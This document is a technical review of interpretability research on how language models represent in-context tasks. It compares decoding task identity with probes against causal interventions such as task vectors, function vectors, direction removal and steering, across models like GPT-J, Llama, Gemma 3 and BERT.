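Two tasks can share all their inputs. One prompt might give the pairs walk → walking and sing → singing, then end with "jump →". Another might give walk → walked and sing → sang, then end the same way. The domain, layout and query are identical, so only the examples determine whether the answer is "jumping" or "jumped". Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, measured how well a model does on these two tasks with only the query. Jhingran trained a small add-on network that adjusts GPT-2-large's activations using a summary of the examples. With the summary, the model got 80% of the "-ing" forms and 83% of the past tenses right. With an add-on trained without the summary, it got only 32% and 40% right.

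The answers in the examples still differ, so a probe could tell these two tasks apart by counting words that end in "-ing". Some pairs of tasks also avoid this problem, such as copying the first word of a list and copying the last word, which use the same vocabulary in both questions and answers.

For in-context tasks, researchers can go beyond decoding by taking an activation from a prompt with examples and inserting it into a prompt without any. If the model then performs the task, the activation was enough to specify it.

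### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, carried out this test in four steps:

1. Write a prompt with several examples of a task, followed by a dummy query and an arrow.
2. Run the model and save the activation of the final arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector, $\theta$.
3. Write a second prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow.
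4. Run the model on it, replace the arrow's activation at layer $L$ with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish.

Because of the dummy query, the vector can't contain the answer to the real one. The second prompt has no examples, so the later layers can't go back to them either. If $T$ is the model, $S$ the examples and $x$ the query, success means that

$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

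where $f$ stands for the run on the second prompt. These are the two steps of the Bayesian account, with the task inferred first and then applied to the query.

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They chose $L$ using separate development data, and intermediate layers worked best. With the inserted vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither vector nor examples, they reached only 10–20%.

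In a stricter version, they left the examples for one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another task that takes the same kind of input.

| Task in the examples | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, nothing inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
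| Present to past | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

One activation therefore outweighed all the examples in the prompt, as we would expect if the network has an internal task signal. The test does not show whether the later layers use one shared procedure with different settings or whether that activation switches on different components for each task.

### Function vectors and prompt format

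A layer's attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that bring the task to the last token. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer followed a rule, and inserted the average output of one head at a time. If $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $y$ the correct answer, the effect of a head with output $a$ and average $\bar a$ is

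$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

To build function vectors for GPT-J, researchers kept the 10 of its 448 attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Researchers add this vector to the last token's activation, which preserves the information already there about the query, whereas a task vector replaces the activation.

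Adding function vectors about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% across six tasks, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers. With 20 other prompt layouts, GPT-J still improved from 6.2% to 40.0%.

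Larger changes in format matter more. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, wrote examples of seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. In the four models they tested, function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues also ranked the heads by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by relation across formats. At most four of the top 20 heads in this ranking were also among the top 20 for effect on the answer.

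They called the summed outputs of the consistent heads a concept vector and compared concept vectors with function vectors in Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt mixed examples of antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". A function vector taken from open English questions about antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one taken from multiple-choice questions about antonyms mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same two sources raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 and 35 points, but concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts without examples. The heads that identify a relation most consistently are therefore mostly different from those that most influence the answer, and a function vector contains the question format as well as the task.

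### Clusters and solutions that appear together

Han and colleagues investigated how such vectors arise in training, using a 12-layer transformer and artificial regression problems. Each input $x$ has 16 coordinates, but the output depends on only four of them:

$$y = \sum_{j \in B_k} w_j x_j + \varepsilon$$

The 16 coordinates form four separate groups, $B_1$ to $B_4$, and the group is the hidden task. The weights $w_j$ are new in every sequence, so the network has to infer both the group and the weights from up to 20 examples. Identifying the group reduces the number of unknown weights from 16 to four, and four examples determine those four almost exactly. Any group can fit four examples exactly, so comparing fits can identify the right group only from the fifth example on.

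Early in training, the activations for all four groups overlapped at layer 5, and the network's errors resembled those of a general method for 16 unknowns. Then the activations for $B_1$ separated from the others, and the error on its sequences dropped abruptly. Later the other three groups separated too, and the errors approached the lowest possible for four unknowns. In two of three repeat runs, one group again improved separately from the rest, while in the third all four improved together.

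The clusters also affected the output. Han and colleagues replaced the layer-5 activations with one group's average. While $B_2$, $B_3$ and $B_4$ still formed a single cluster, swapping among them barely changed the error, but swapping one of them with $B_1$ raised it sharply. At the end of training, any swap raised the error, and inserting a group's own average lowered it.

Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the network also relied on different heads for different groups. In the fourth layer, for example, one head mattered for one group and a different head for another. The study presents this as evidence of a separate algorithm for each group. But these heads are in or before the layer where the clusters form, so they may help to recognise the group instead of solving the regression. If so, the network uses separate heads to recognise the groups but could still solve the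 regression with a shared procedure.

Tasks didn't always form separate clusters. In another experiment, eight groups overlapped within two sets of four, and the network separated the two sets but not the groups inside each set. Activations also overlapped in the network trained on several regression families, but this result is less certain because the paper describes the plots inconsistently. The main text lists the families as linear, sparse linear, leaky ReLU (two straight pieces) and quadratic regression, while an appendix describes the same plots as showing clear separation between linear, cubic and sinusoidal regression. Removing single heads also had little effect in this network, so it provides only weak evidence that the families share heads. The experiment with overlapping groups is a better example of a network solving tasks without separating them.

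### Task decodability in Llama-3.1-8B

For language models, Han and colleagues built two sets of tasks with nearly identical inputs. In the first, each input is a sentence from the Wall Street Journal, and the answer is its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. In the second, each input is a pair of five-digit binary numbers, and the answer is the result of applying one of six logical operators to each pair of corresponding digits. Both sets also have a Null task with random answers. The model normally gets four examples and never sees the name of the part of speech or operator.

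Their measure, task decodability, uses nearest neighbours. They saved the activation just before the answer for 100 prompts per task. For each one, they found the 10 most similar among all the others and predicted the most common task label in that group:

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = z_i]$$

Here $z_i$ is the true task and $\hat z_i$ the prediction. The score peaked at layer 15 of 32 for tags and layer 13 for operators, and the later experiments used those layers. The score also rose with the number of examples. Nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed distinct clusters, but adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with Null.

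The operators may overlap because some of them produce the same proportion of ones. On random inputs, a quarter of the answer digits are ones for AND and NOR, half for XOR, XNOR and Null, and three quarters for OR and NAND. With four examples, which contain 20 answer digits, a classifier that only counted the ones would pick the right operator out of six about 42% of the time, or the right task out of seven about 36% of the time if we include Null. The average task decodability in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.43, so much of that score could come from tracking the proportion of ones, without any representation of the operator. This can't be the whole explanation, since with ten examples AND had a distinct cluster even though NOR produces just as many ones. Vocabulary doesn't explain the overlap for tags either, since prepositions overlapped with Null even though they are a small, easily recognised set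 of words, like pronouns.

To test whether the model uses these activations, Han and colleagues replaced them with the average for the correct task or for Null. For well-separated tasks such as nouns, verbs, AND and OR, the correct average improved performance by up to about 14%, and the Null average lowered it by up to about 15%, which shows that the activations affect performance. For overlapping tasks, the changes were about 2% and 6%. We would expect these smaller changes anyway, because inserting the Null average can't change much if it resembles the task's own. Accuracy on the overlapping tasks also tended to be low already, so it had less room to fall.

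Tasks with higher decodability also had higher accuracy. The same held in Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, in Llama-3.1-70B, and in Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. Decodability and accuracy also rose together during the pretraining of OLMo-7B, but almost every ability improves during pretraining, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Better decodability and better accuracy can come apart

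Han and colleagues then tried to change decodability directly. They fine-tuned either the first or the last 10 layers of Llama-3.1-8B on each set of tasks. In a separate test without fine-tuning, they added the task's name to the prompt.

| Version | Tags: decodability | Tags: accuracy | Operators: decodability | Operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
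| First 10 layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They conclude that early layers identify the task, that later layers carry it out, and that better identification improves performance. Tuning the first 10 layers improved accuracy the most and raised decodability almost as much as naming the task did. But the later layers depend on the early layers' output, so tuning the early layers may have improved execution as well.

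The unchanged decodability after tuning the last 10 layers isn't a finding. Those are layers 23 to 32, and changes there can't affect an activation at layer 13 or 15. What needs explaining is the rise in operator accuracy from 26.2% to 66.3%. Suppose the later layers always chose the operator that the nearest neighbours indicate and then applied it perfectly. They would choose correctly on 43% of the prompts. On the rest, a wrong operator could still give the right answer by luck. Two different operators agree on at most three of the four possible pairs of input digits, so they agree on all five digits with a probability of at most $(3/4)^5 \approx 0.24$. Accuracy could then be no higher than

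$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.24 \approx 0.57$$

The tuned model did better than this, so its last layers must have contained more information about the operator than the nearest neighbours revealed. That information may have been in directions that contribute little to the distances between activations, or attention in the later layers may have retrieved it from the examples. Low task decodability therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to infer the task.

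By contrast, naming the task in the prompt raised tag decodability to 0.97, slightly above that of the model with its first 10 layers tuned, but accuracy was only half that model's. Han and colleagues warn that the probes may be responding to the different inputs, and operators were indeed easy to decode from the first layers on. A probe can decode the task perfectly from a model with the words "first noun" in its prompt even when the model fails to find the noun.

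*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) describes a similar progression across layers for classification tasks. Early layers make the activations for different labels easier to separate. That separation isn't enough to produce the right word; later layers also have to align the activations with the directions that the output step uses for the label words.

### Gemma 3: decodable at most tokens, transferable at few

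A decodability score at one token can't show where else in the prompt the task can be decoded. In a Google DeepMind study, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared several positions in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their 14 tasks included antonyms, capitals, French translation, picking one word from a list of five, and counting the colours among three words. In every prompt, a line starting with "Q:" gave the input and a line starting with "A:" gave the answer. These markers are the same in all tasks, so their activations can contain task information only if attention has moved it there from other tokens.

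At each position and layer, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the task, using 100 activations per task and holding out a quarter of them for testing. Chance accuracy was 7%. They also inserted activations from each marker into the same marker of a prompt without examples. They chose the best layer for each task using 50 queries, trying every third layer in the two smaller models and every sixth in the largest. Middle layers usually worked best, and layer 29 was the most common choice in the 27B model.

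| Position | Naming the task | Restoring the task in a prompt without examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Q" | Almost perfect | Close to zero for most tasks |
| Colon after "Q" | Almost perfect | Close to zero for most tasks; partly works when moved to the final colon |
| Line break before "A" | Almost perfect | Close to zero for most tasks |
| "A" | Almost perfect | Close to zero for most tasks |
| Colon after "A" | Almost perfect | Works well for 12 of 14 tasks |

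Neither kind of information appeared before the first complete example. After that, the task could be decoded throughout the prompt, while the transferable information appeared at the colon before each answer and was mostly absent between those colons. The few successful transfers at other markers came from tasks such as picking the first word of a list, where the answer often starts with the same token as the input.

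Some of the 14 tasks have different vocabularies, which makes them easier to tell apart. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the decoding with nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. These tasks still differ in length, with lists of three or five words and answers of one to five words. Counting the words in the questions and answers sorts the nine tasks into five groups, so a probe using only these lengths could be right 56% of the time. Higher accuracy requires information about the rule, such as whether it reverses a list or shifts it.

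When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1 to 32, accuracy with the inserted activation rose roughly in proportion to the model's normal accuracy with the same number of examples. The activation at one token can therefore combine information from the whole prompt.

### Tasks that resist transfer

Two tasks that didn't follow this pattern were counting the colours and counting the fruits among three words. In all three Gemma 3 models, activations from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the normal accuracy on these tasks, even though the models got much better at both with more examples. Even this partial recovery may not mean that the activations represent counting, because an activation that only made the model answer with a small number would sometimes produce the right one.

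Li and colleagues suggest that counting depends on intermediate results that a single activation doesn't hold. The method could also be the cause, because inserting a task vector overwrites any information about the query already held at the colon, and counting may need that information. Function vectors leave the old activation in place, but they didn't fix counting in Qwen3 and didn't restore any task in Gemma 3.

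The team repeated the main experiments on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Task identity was again decodable almost everywhere, and the transferable activations again came mainly from the colon before the answer. This time four tasks failed to transfer: the two counting tasks, translating from English to French, and picking the first of five words. Picking the first word needs no counting and hardly any intermediate results, so complexity can't be the only reason a task fails to transfer.

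Transplanting a single activation also fell short on longer answers. In one task, the model had to translate the first word into French and give the opposite of the second, turning "liberal, continue" into "libéral, stop". The activation at the colon restored the first part but not the second. Li and colleagues then inserted activations at the comma between the two answers. With an activation from the colon, accuracy on the next word was below 1%. With one from the matching comma in a prompt with examples, it was 30–46% in the Gemma models and 20–29% in the Qwen models, but the models still failed on the words after that. The model seems to form the usable signal for each part just before producing that part, although a probe could have identified the combined task long before.

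### One probe for both kinds of token

Even if the task can be decoded at both "Q" and the final colon, it may be represented differently at each. To check, Li and colleagues trained probes on the other markers and tested them on the final colon, using layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B and all their tasks, including those with longer answers. Accuracy was 75% for tasks that involved rearranging or selecting several items from a list, and 100% for the rest. Leaving the first colon out of the training data raised the 75% to 81%. Guessing among all the tasks would give about 3%.

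Tokens that can restore the task and tokens that can't therefore share much of the same identity signal. A monitor built on such a probe would give the same output for both and couldn't indicate which activation the model was about to act on.

Li and colleagues conclude that identifiable and transferable information occupy partly overlapping sets of directions. They found the 20 directions along which the transferable activations varied most. For the simpler tasks, 40–60% of the probe's direction lay within these 20, compared with 10–25% for the list operations. When they kept only these 20 directions, probes still identified nearly all of the simpler tasks but only 35% of the list operations. However, the directions that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that make the model perform the task, so the probe's overlap with the latter could be larger or smaller than these figures.

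### What makes a decodable task usable

A task is identifiable at a position if a classifier can tell which task it is from the activation there. It is usable if inserting that activation into a prompt without the examples makes the model perform the task. In the small transformer of Gibson and colleagues, the two coincided, since a linear decoder could identify the Markov chain from the same vector that determined the predictions. By contrast, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports function vectors that led models to answers even though applying the output step to intermediate layers didn't reveal those answers at any layer.

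In Gemma 3, the main difference is token position. The model produces the first word of its answer at the final colon, so the remaining layers can use any information present there. Information at "Q" affects the answer only if attention carries it to a later token, which rarely happens in a prompt without examples.

Token position also explains an apparent conflict with the original task vector results. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) could identify eight tasks perfectly from the last token of the examples in Llama-3.2-3B, but replacing a single activation never made the model switch tasks, at any of the 28 layers. They tried only that token and the first token of the query, not the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues inserted their task vectors. It is also unsurprising that a probe can tell tasks apart at an example's answer, since an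 uppercase word or a number already indicates the task.

When Cheng and Zhang replaced all the example tokens at layer 8, up to 96% of the outputs switched to the other task. This worked only for a few task pairs with similar output formats, and the average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%. The task did not transfer even between writing a word in uppercase and writing it in uppercase with a full stop. Like the function vectors that favoured an opening bracket, these activations seem to specify the form of an answer as well as the rule.

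The rest of the network must also be able to carry out the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one artificial example, a weighted mixture of the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the network estimates the rule from its examples as

$$W \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

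With one artificial example $(\bar x, \bar y)$, this becomes $\bar y \bar x^\top$, which turns every query into a multiple of $\bar y$ and so can't map many words to their different opposites.

In real models, the vector can also work by selecting a rule that the weights already contain. Jhingran trained one fixed vector per task for GPT-2-large and tested it on new words. The vector for turning "-ing" forms back into the present tense was right 82% of the time, compared with 66% for ten examples in the prompt. For antonyms, the vector was right 42% of the time and the examples 70%. Jhingran attributes the difference to inflection mostly following rules, whereas each word's opposite is a separate fact. The add-on network that used a summary of the examples could use it to select a familiar task, but was almost always wrong on tasks absent from its training.

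An apparent transfer also needs a control for everything else the activation contains. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that the model needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Moving their activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But activations from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338, so the activations had carried over general context, not the operation.

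## Interventions along the probe's direction

Inserting a task vector replaces a whole activation, so it also transfers everything else the activation holds. A probe allows a narrower test because its weights define a single direction. Researchers can change an activation along only that direction, run the remaining layers, and measure the output. The three common changes use $v$, the probe's direction scaled to length 1.

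| Change | New activation | What an effect on the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | The output depends on this direction |
| Steering | $h + \beta v$ | A push along this direction is enough to change the output |
| Swap | $h + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h)\,v$ | The value from another prompt is enough to change the output |

Almost any change to an activation may disturb the output, so researchers repeat the test with random directions. A random vector of the same length is a fair comparison for steering, but removing a random direction is a weak control for removal, because an activation is almost perpendicular to that direction and barely changes. A stricter control scales the random change until it is as large as the change made by removing the probe's direction.

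### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from BERT to find out which kinds it needs to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the last layer, removed the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until no classifier did clearly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

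| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

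Phrase starts were easy to decode from BERT's layers, but BERT performed just as well after that information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information did hurt its performance. The result for grammatical relations means little, because the removal left only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did almost as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with a property's importance, but they compared only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation. The phrase result is partly due to the set-up, because BERT could see the word it had to predict and hardly needed the sentence structure. When they masked the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

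With masked words, they also removed part of speech at each layer in turn. Removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where probes decode a property best is therefore not necessarily the layer where it matters most.

### Removing one direction may not remove the label

Many later studies remove only the probe's own direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows with a two-neuron example why this can fail. Suppose a layer stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first neuron. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second neuron. If the later layers use the first neuron, the output suffers even though the layer still contains the label. If they use the second, the output stays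 the same even though the network depends on the label.

Jiang found both patterns in small networks trained to track a running state, such as how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still read the nesting depth perfectly. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned to track whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, removing one direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but erasing the label with the repeated procedure from *Amnesic Probing* eliminated almost all of it. Full erasure reduced two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

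Removing a single direction can be enough if it is the right one. In Jiang's example, the difference between the two class means points along (1, 1), and removing that direction deletes both copies. For any two classes, removing the difference between their means makes the means equal, and Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes fail when the class means are equal. With 12 classes, removing 11 directions is enough, far fewer than the 264 that Elazar and colleagues removed. But this also removes any confound that shifts the class means in the same directions.

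The check with a refitted probe also needs new data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested directions that separate types of error in a medical language model. Removing three of these directions lowered classification accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to find them, but by only 0.2 points on a separate half of the data.

### Switching the output language

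Language is the domain label with the clearest interventions. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) worked with pairs of languages in the 24-layer model Qwen 3.5-2B. At each layer he computed the 150 directions along which activations varied most and kept the one that best separated the two languages. This direction serves the same purpose as a probe, though it was not trained as one.

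Adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 while the model answered English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. The added vector was five times the average difference between the languages, well outside the normal range. At layer 17, a vector three times the difference still produced 94.9% Chinese characters. Steering from English to Spanish also worked, so the effect doesn't depend on a change of script.

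On Chinese prompts, by contrast, removing the direction in early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89.0%, while removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%. The model may still use language information before the last layer. Srivastav removed only one direction, so other directions may still have held the language, and later layers could also recover it from other parts of the activations. At the last layer, the direction may simply raise the scores of Chinese words.

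### Task identity in models trained on images

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used text-only prompts to compare decoding with removal in models trained on both images and text. In one task, "navigate", the model reads a list of movements and decides whether they lead back to the start. In another, it decides whether a logical expression is true.

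The probe decoded the task from the last input token of 250 prompts per task. In Chameleon-7B, the intervention removed the direction given by the difference between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens, rather than a direction taken from the probe. The outcome measure was the model's accuracy on each task.

A probe on the full activation identified the task with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, as expected, since one task contains words like "left" and the other words like "True". The effect of removing the probe's direction was concentrated in far fewer layers. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigate by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the logical expressions by 5.6. Accuracy on navigate fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, by at most 6 at layers 0 to 4, and not at all at layer 20.

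Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses vision-related representations for spatial reasoning. Random directions scaled to remove the same amount had no comparable effect, so the direction matters. But navigate has only two possible answers, so a model that lost its spatial information and kept answering should get about half the questions right. Chameleon-7B's accuracy fell from 42.0% to about 14%, and that of Emu3, another model, fell from 41.6% to zero. These models must have given mostly invalid answers or consistently wrong ones, so the removal disrupted more than spatial information.

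BAGEL, a model with separate paths for understanding and generating images, seems to show the opposite pattern. For the understanding path, a full probe again identified the task almost perfectly at every layer. Accuracy varied with depth only when the probe was restricted to the component along the text–image direction. Even this localised signal is weak, since the restricted probe scored 70–74% at layers 25 to 27 and was more than two standard deviations above random directions only at layer 27.

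Zhang and colleagues then removed 30% of this component at layers 21 to 27. Scores fell 7.3 points more on the control tasks than on the spatial tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. They therefore found no evidence that the intervention selectively harmed spatial tasks, though it may still have had other effects. When they removed 16 directions instead, scores fell 32.3 points on the control tasks and 19.7 on the spatial tasks.

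The mismatch was largest in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, the text–image direction identified the task only 54.0% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the text–image direction at that layer lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points and barely affected a logic task.

These results are compatible because the probe identifies which task the prompt sets, while removing a direction tests whether the model can still perform that task. A direction that stores an object's position could be essential for navigation but have the same average value in both tasks. To test whether a network uses task identity, researchers need to move the activation towards the other task and check whether the model starts performing that task. Hendel and colleagues did this with whole activations.

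### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with intervention in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes. The transformer turns each square patch of the image into a token and produces its answer from one extra token, called CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count. To intervene, they moved whole tokens between images instead of changing them along the probe's direction.

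| Token | Layers | Decoding the count | Moving the token to another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak, improving with depth | Changes the answer |
| Object | Last | Above 90% | No effect |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% | No effect |
| CLS | Last | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

The architecture explains much of this. After the last attention step, an object token can no longer influence CLS, so any count information it holds cannot affect the answer. In the middle layers, CLS already holds the count, but if an intervention replaces that count, later attention steps can restore the original from the object tokens.

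The activations of object tokens in the middle layers contained information about the rest of the image. When two images shared a square and one of them also had a rectangle, moving the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though a square was already there. The activation did not simply encode the total, because a token from a three-object image raised the count in a one-object image to 2 but never to 3.

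The probes had only 750 training images for 768 coordinates, so they may have missed some of this information. But probes on the last layers reached over 90% accuracy with the same number of images, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a probe can favour unused directions

Even if a network uses a variable, a probe for it can point in a useless direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this for linear regression probes, which predict a number rather than a class. They describe the activations along their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions whose values don't correlate with one another. The best weight for each direction can then be worked out separately. With $\sigma^2$ for the variance along a direction, $c$ for its covariance with the target, $n$ for the number of prompts and $\lambda$ for the penalty on large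 weights,

$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Without a penalty, the weight is $c/\sigma^2$. A direction unrelated to the target still has a covariance with it of about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$ by chance, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Its weight is then about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the direction's variance shrinks.

In a hypothetical example with 10,000 prompts and a target with variance 1, the network uses direction A and ignores direction B. The covariance between B and the target is a typical chance value.

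| | Direction A (used) | Direction B (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.25 | 1 |
| Weight with $\lambda = 100$ | 0.249 | 0.0099 |

Without a penalty, the probe points 76 degrees away from A. This barely affects its predictions, because B typically adds only about 0.01 to them, compared with 0.5 for A, but it makes the intervention fail. If the source prompt is 4 units higher than the base prompt along A and equal along B, a swap along the probe's direction raises A by just 0.24 and moves B by 0.94, which is 94 times B's standard deviation. With the penalty, the probe points about 2 degrees from A, and the same swap raises A by 3.99.

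Emneby and colleagues found this problem when they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people born in the twentieth century. They swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the source person's. With an unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained on the results of such swaps reduced it to 6.4 and was only 26 degrees from the penalised probe's direction.

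Their remedy is to fit probes with a range of penalties and keep the one whose interventions work best. Choosing by accuracy on new prompts may not be enough. In Llama, it would have favoured the penalised probe, whose error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the unpenalised one. But in a small transformer trained on a three-state process, the unpenalised probe predicted unseen data about ten times better than the penalised one, yet interventions along its direction had almost no effect on the output. That example is extreme because 91.5% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of $10^{-18}$, which is probably rounding error.

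The penalty was chosen and evaluated on the same data, so the improvement may be slightly overstated. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the probe's direction, since a confound with high variance would keep its weight in the probe.

The formula doesn't cover logistic regression, the usual probe for domain and task, but the penalty matters there too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes for truth with different penalties. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely between no penalty and the strongest penalty.

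Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, propose a different remedy, restricting probes to the directions in which small changes strongly affect the output. They found that this sensitivity was concentrated in roughly 1% of the dimensions. The restriction improved steering by 17% to 118% across four language models and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. But the sensitive directions varied with the context, so a direction that works on one prompt may fail on another.

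### A truth direction split into features

Tiwari and colleagues went on to ask which parts of a direction affect the model's answers. They used a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under instructions to answer wrongly. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, provided 16,384 candidates. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

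$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features in two ways: by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, and by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The share of answers that changed depended on which set of features they removed.

| Removed at layer 20 | Answers changed |
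|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6–7% |
| 16 random features | Under 1% |

Alignment is a poor guide because it doesn't account for $f_i$. A perfectly aligned feature that is never active adds nothing to the score, and removing it changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took the features' strength into account, they were able to use the probe to identify 16 features with almost as much effect as the whole direction. The title is therefore too pessimistic about this probe, since its direction clearly influences the output.

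It is less clear that the features control truthfulness. Among 800 statements, removing the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Removing them may push answers towards "False" in general rather than remove information about the statements. Setting each feature to its average strength instead of zero would help to distinguish these explanations.

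### What decoding adds to an intervention

Huang and Chang also defend probes, because moving a token shows that it influences the answer but not whether it carries the count or some intermediate result. Similarly, removing the text–image direction in Chameleon-7B changes the answers, but without decoding we can't tell whether that direction holds positions, a cue for the answer format or something else. Quirke's attention heads for clock arithmetic are a similar case.

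Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out which claims each kind of evidence supports. A successful probe shows that a property, such as task or domain identity, can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that a change at that layer affects the output under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the mechanism.

| Decoding | Intervention | Supported conclusion |
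|---|---|---|
| Works on new sources | A swap makes the model act as if it faced the other task or domain, and random directions don't | A signal at this site influences which task or domain the model acts on |
| Works | Removal lowers accuracy, but a refitted probe still reads the identity | The model depends on this direction, perhaps for another reason |
| Works | Removal has no effect, and refitted linear probes fail | On these prompts, the output doesn't need linearly decodable identity at this site |
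| Fails | Moving the whole activation changes the output | The site matters, but its content is unknown |

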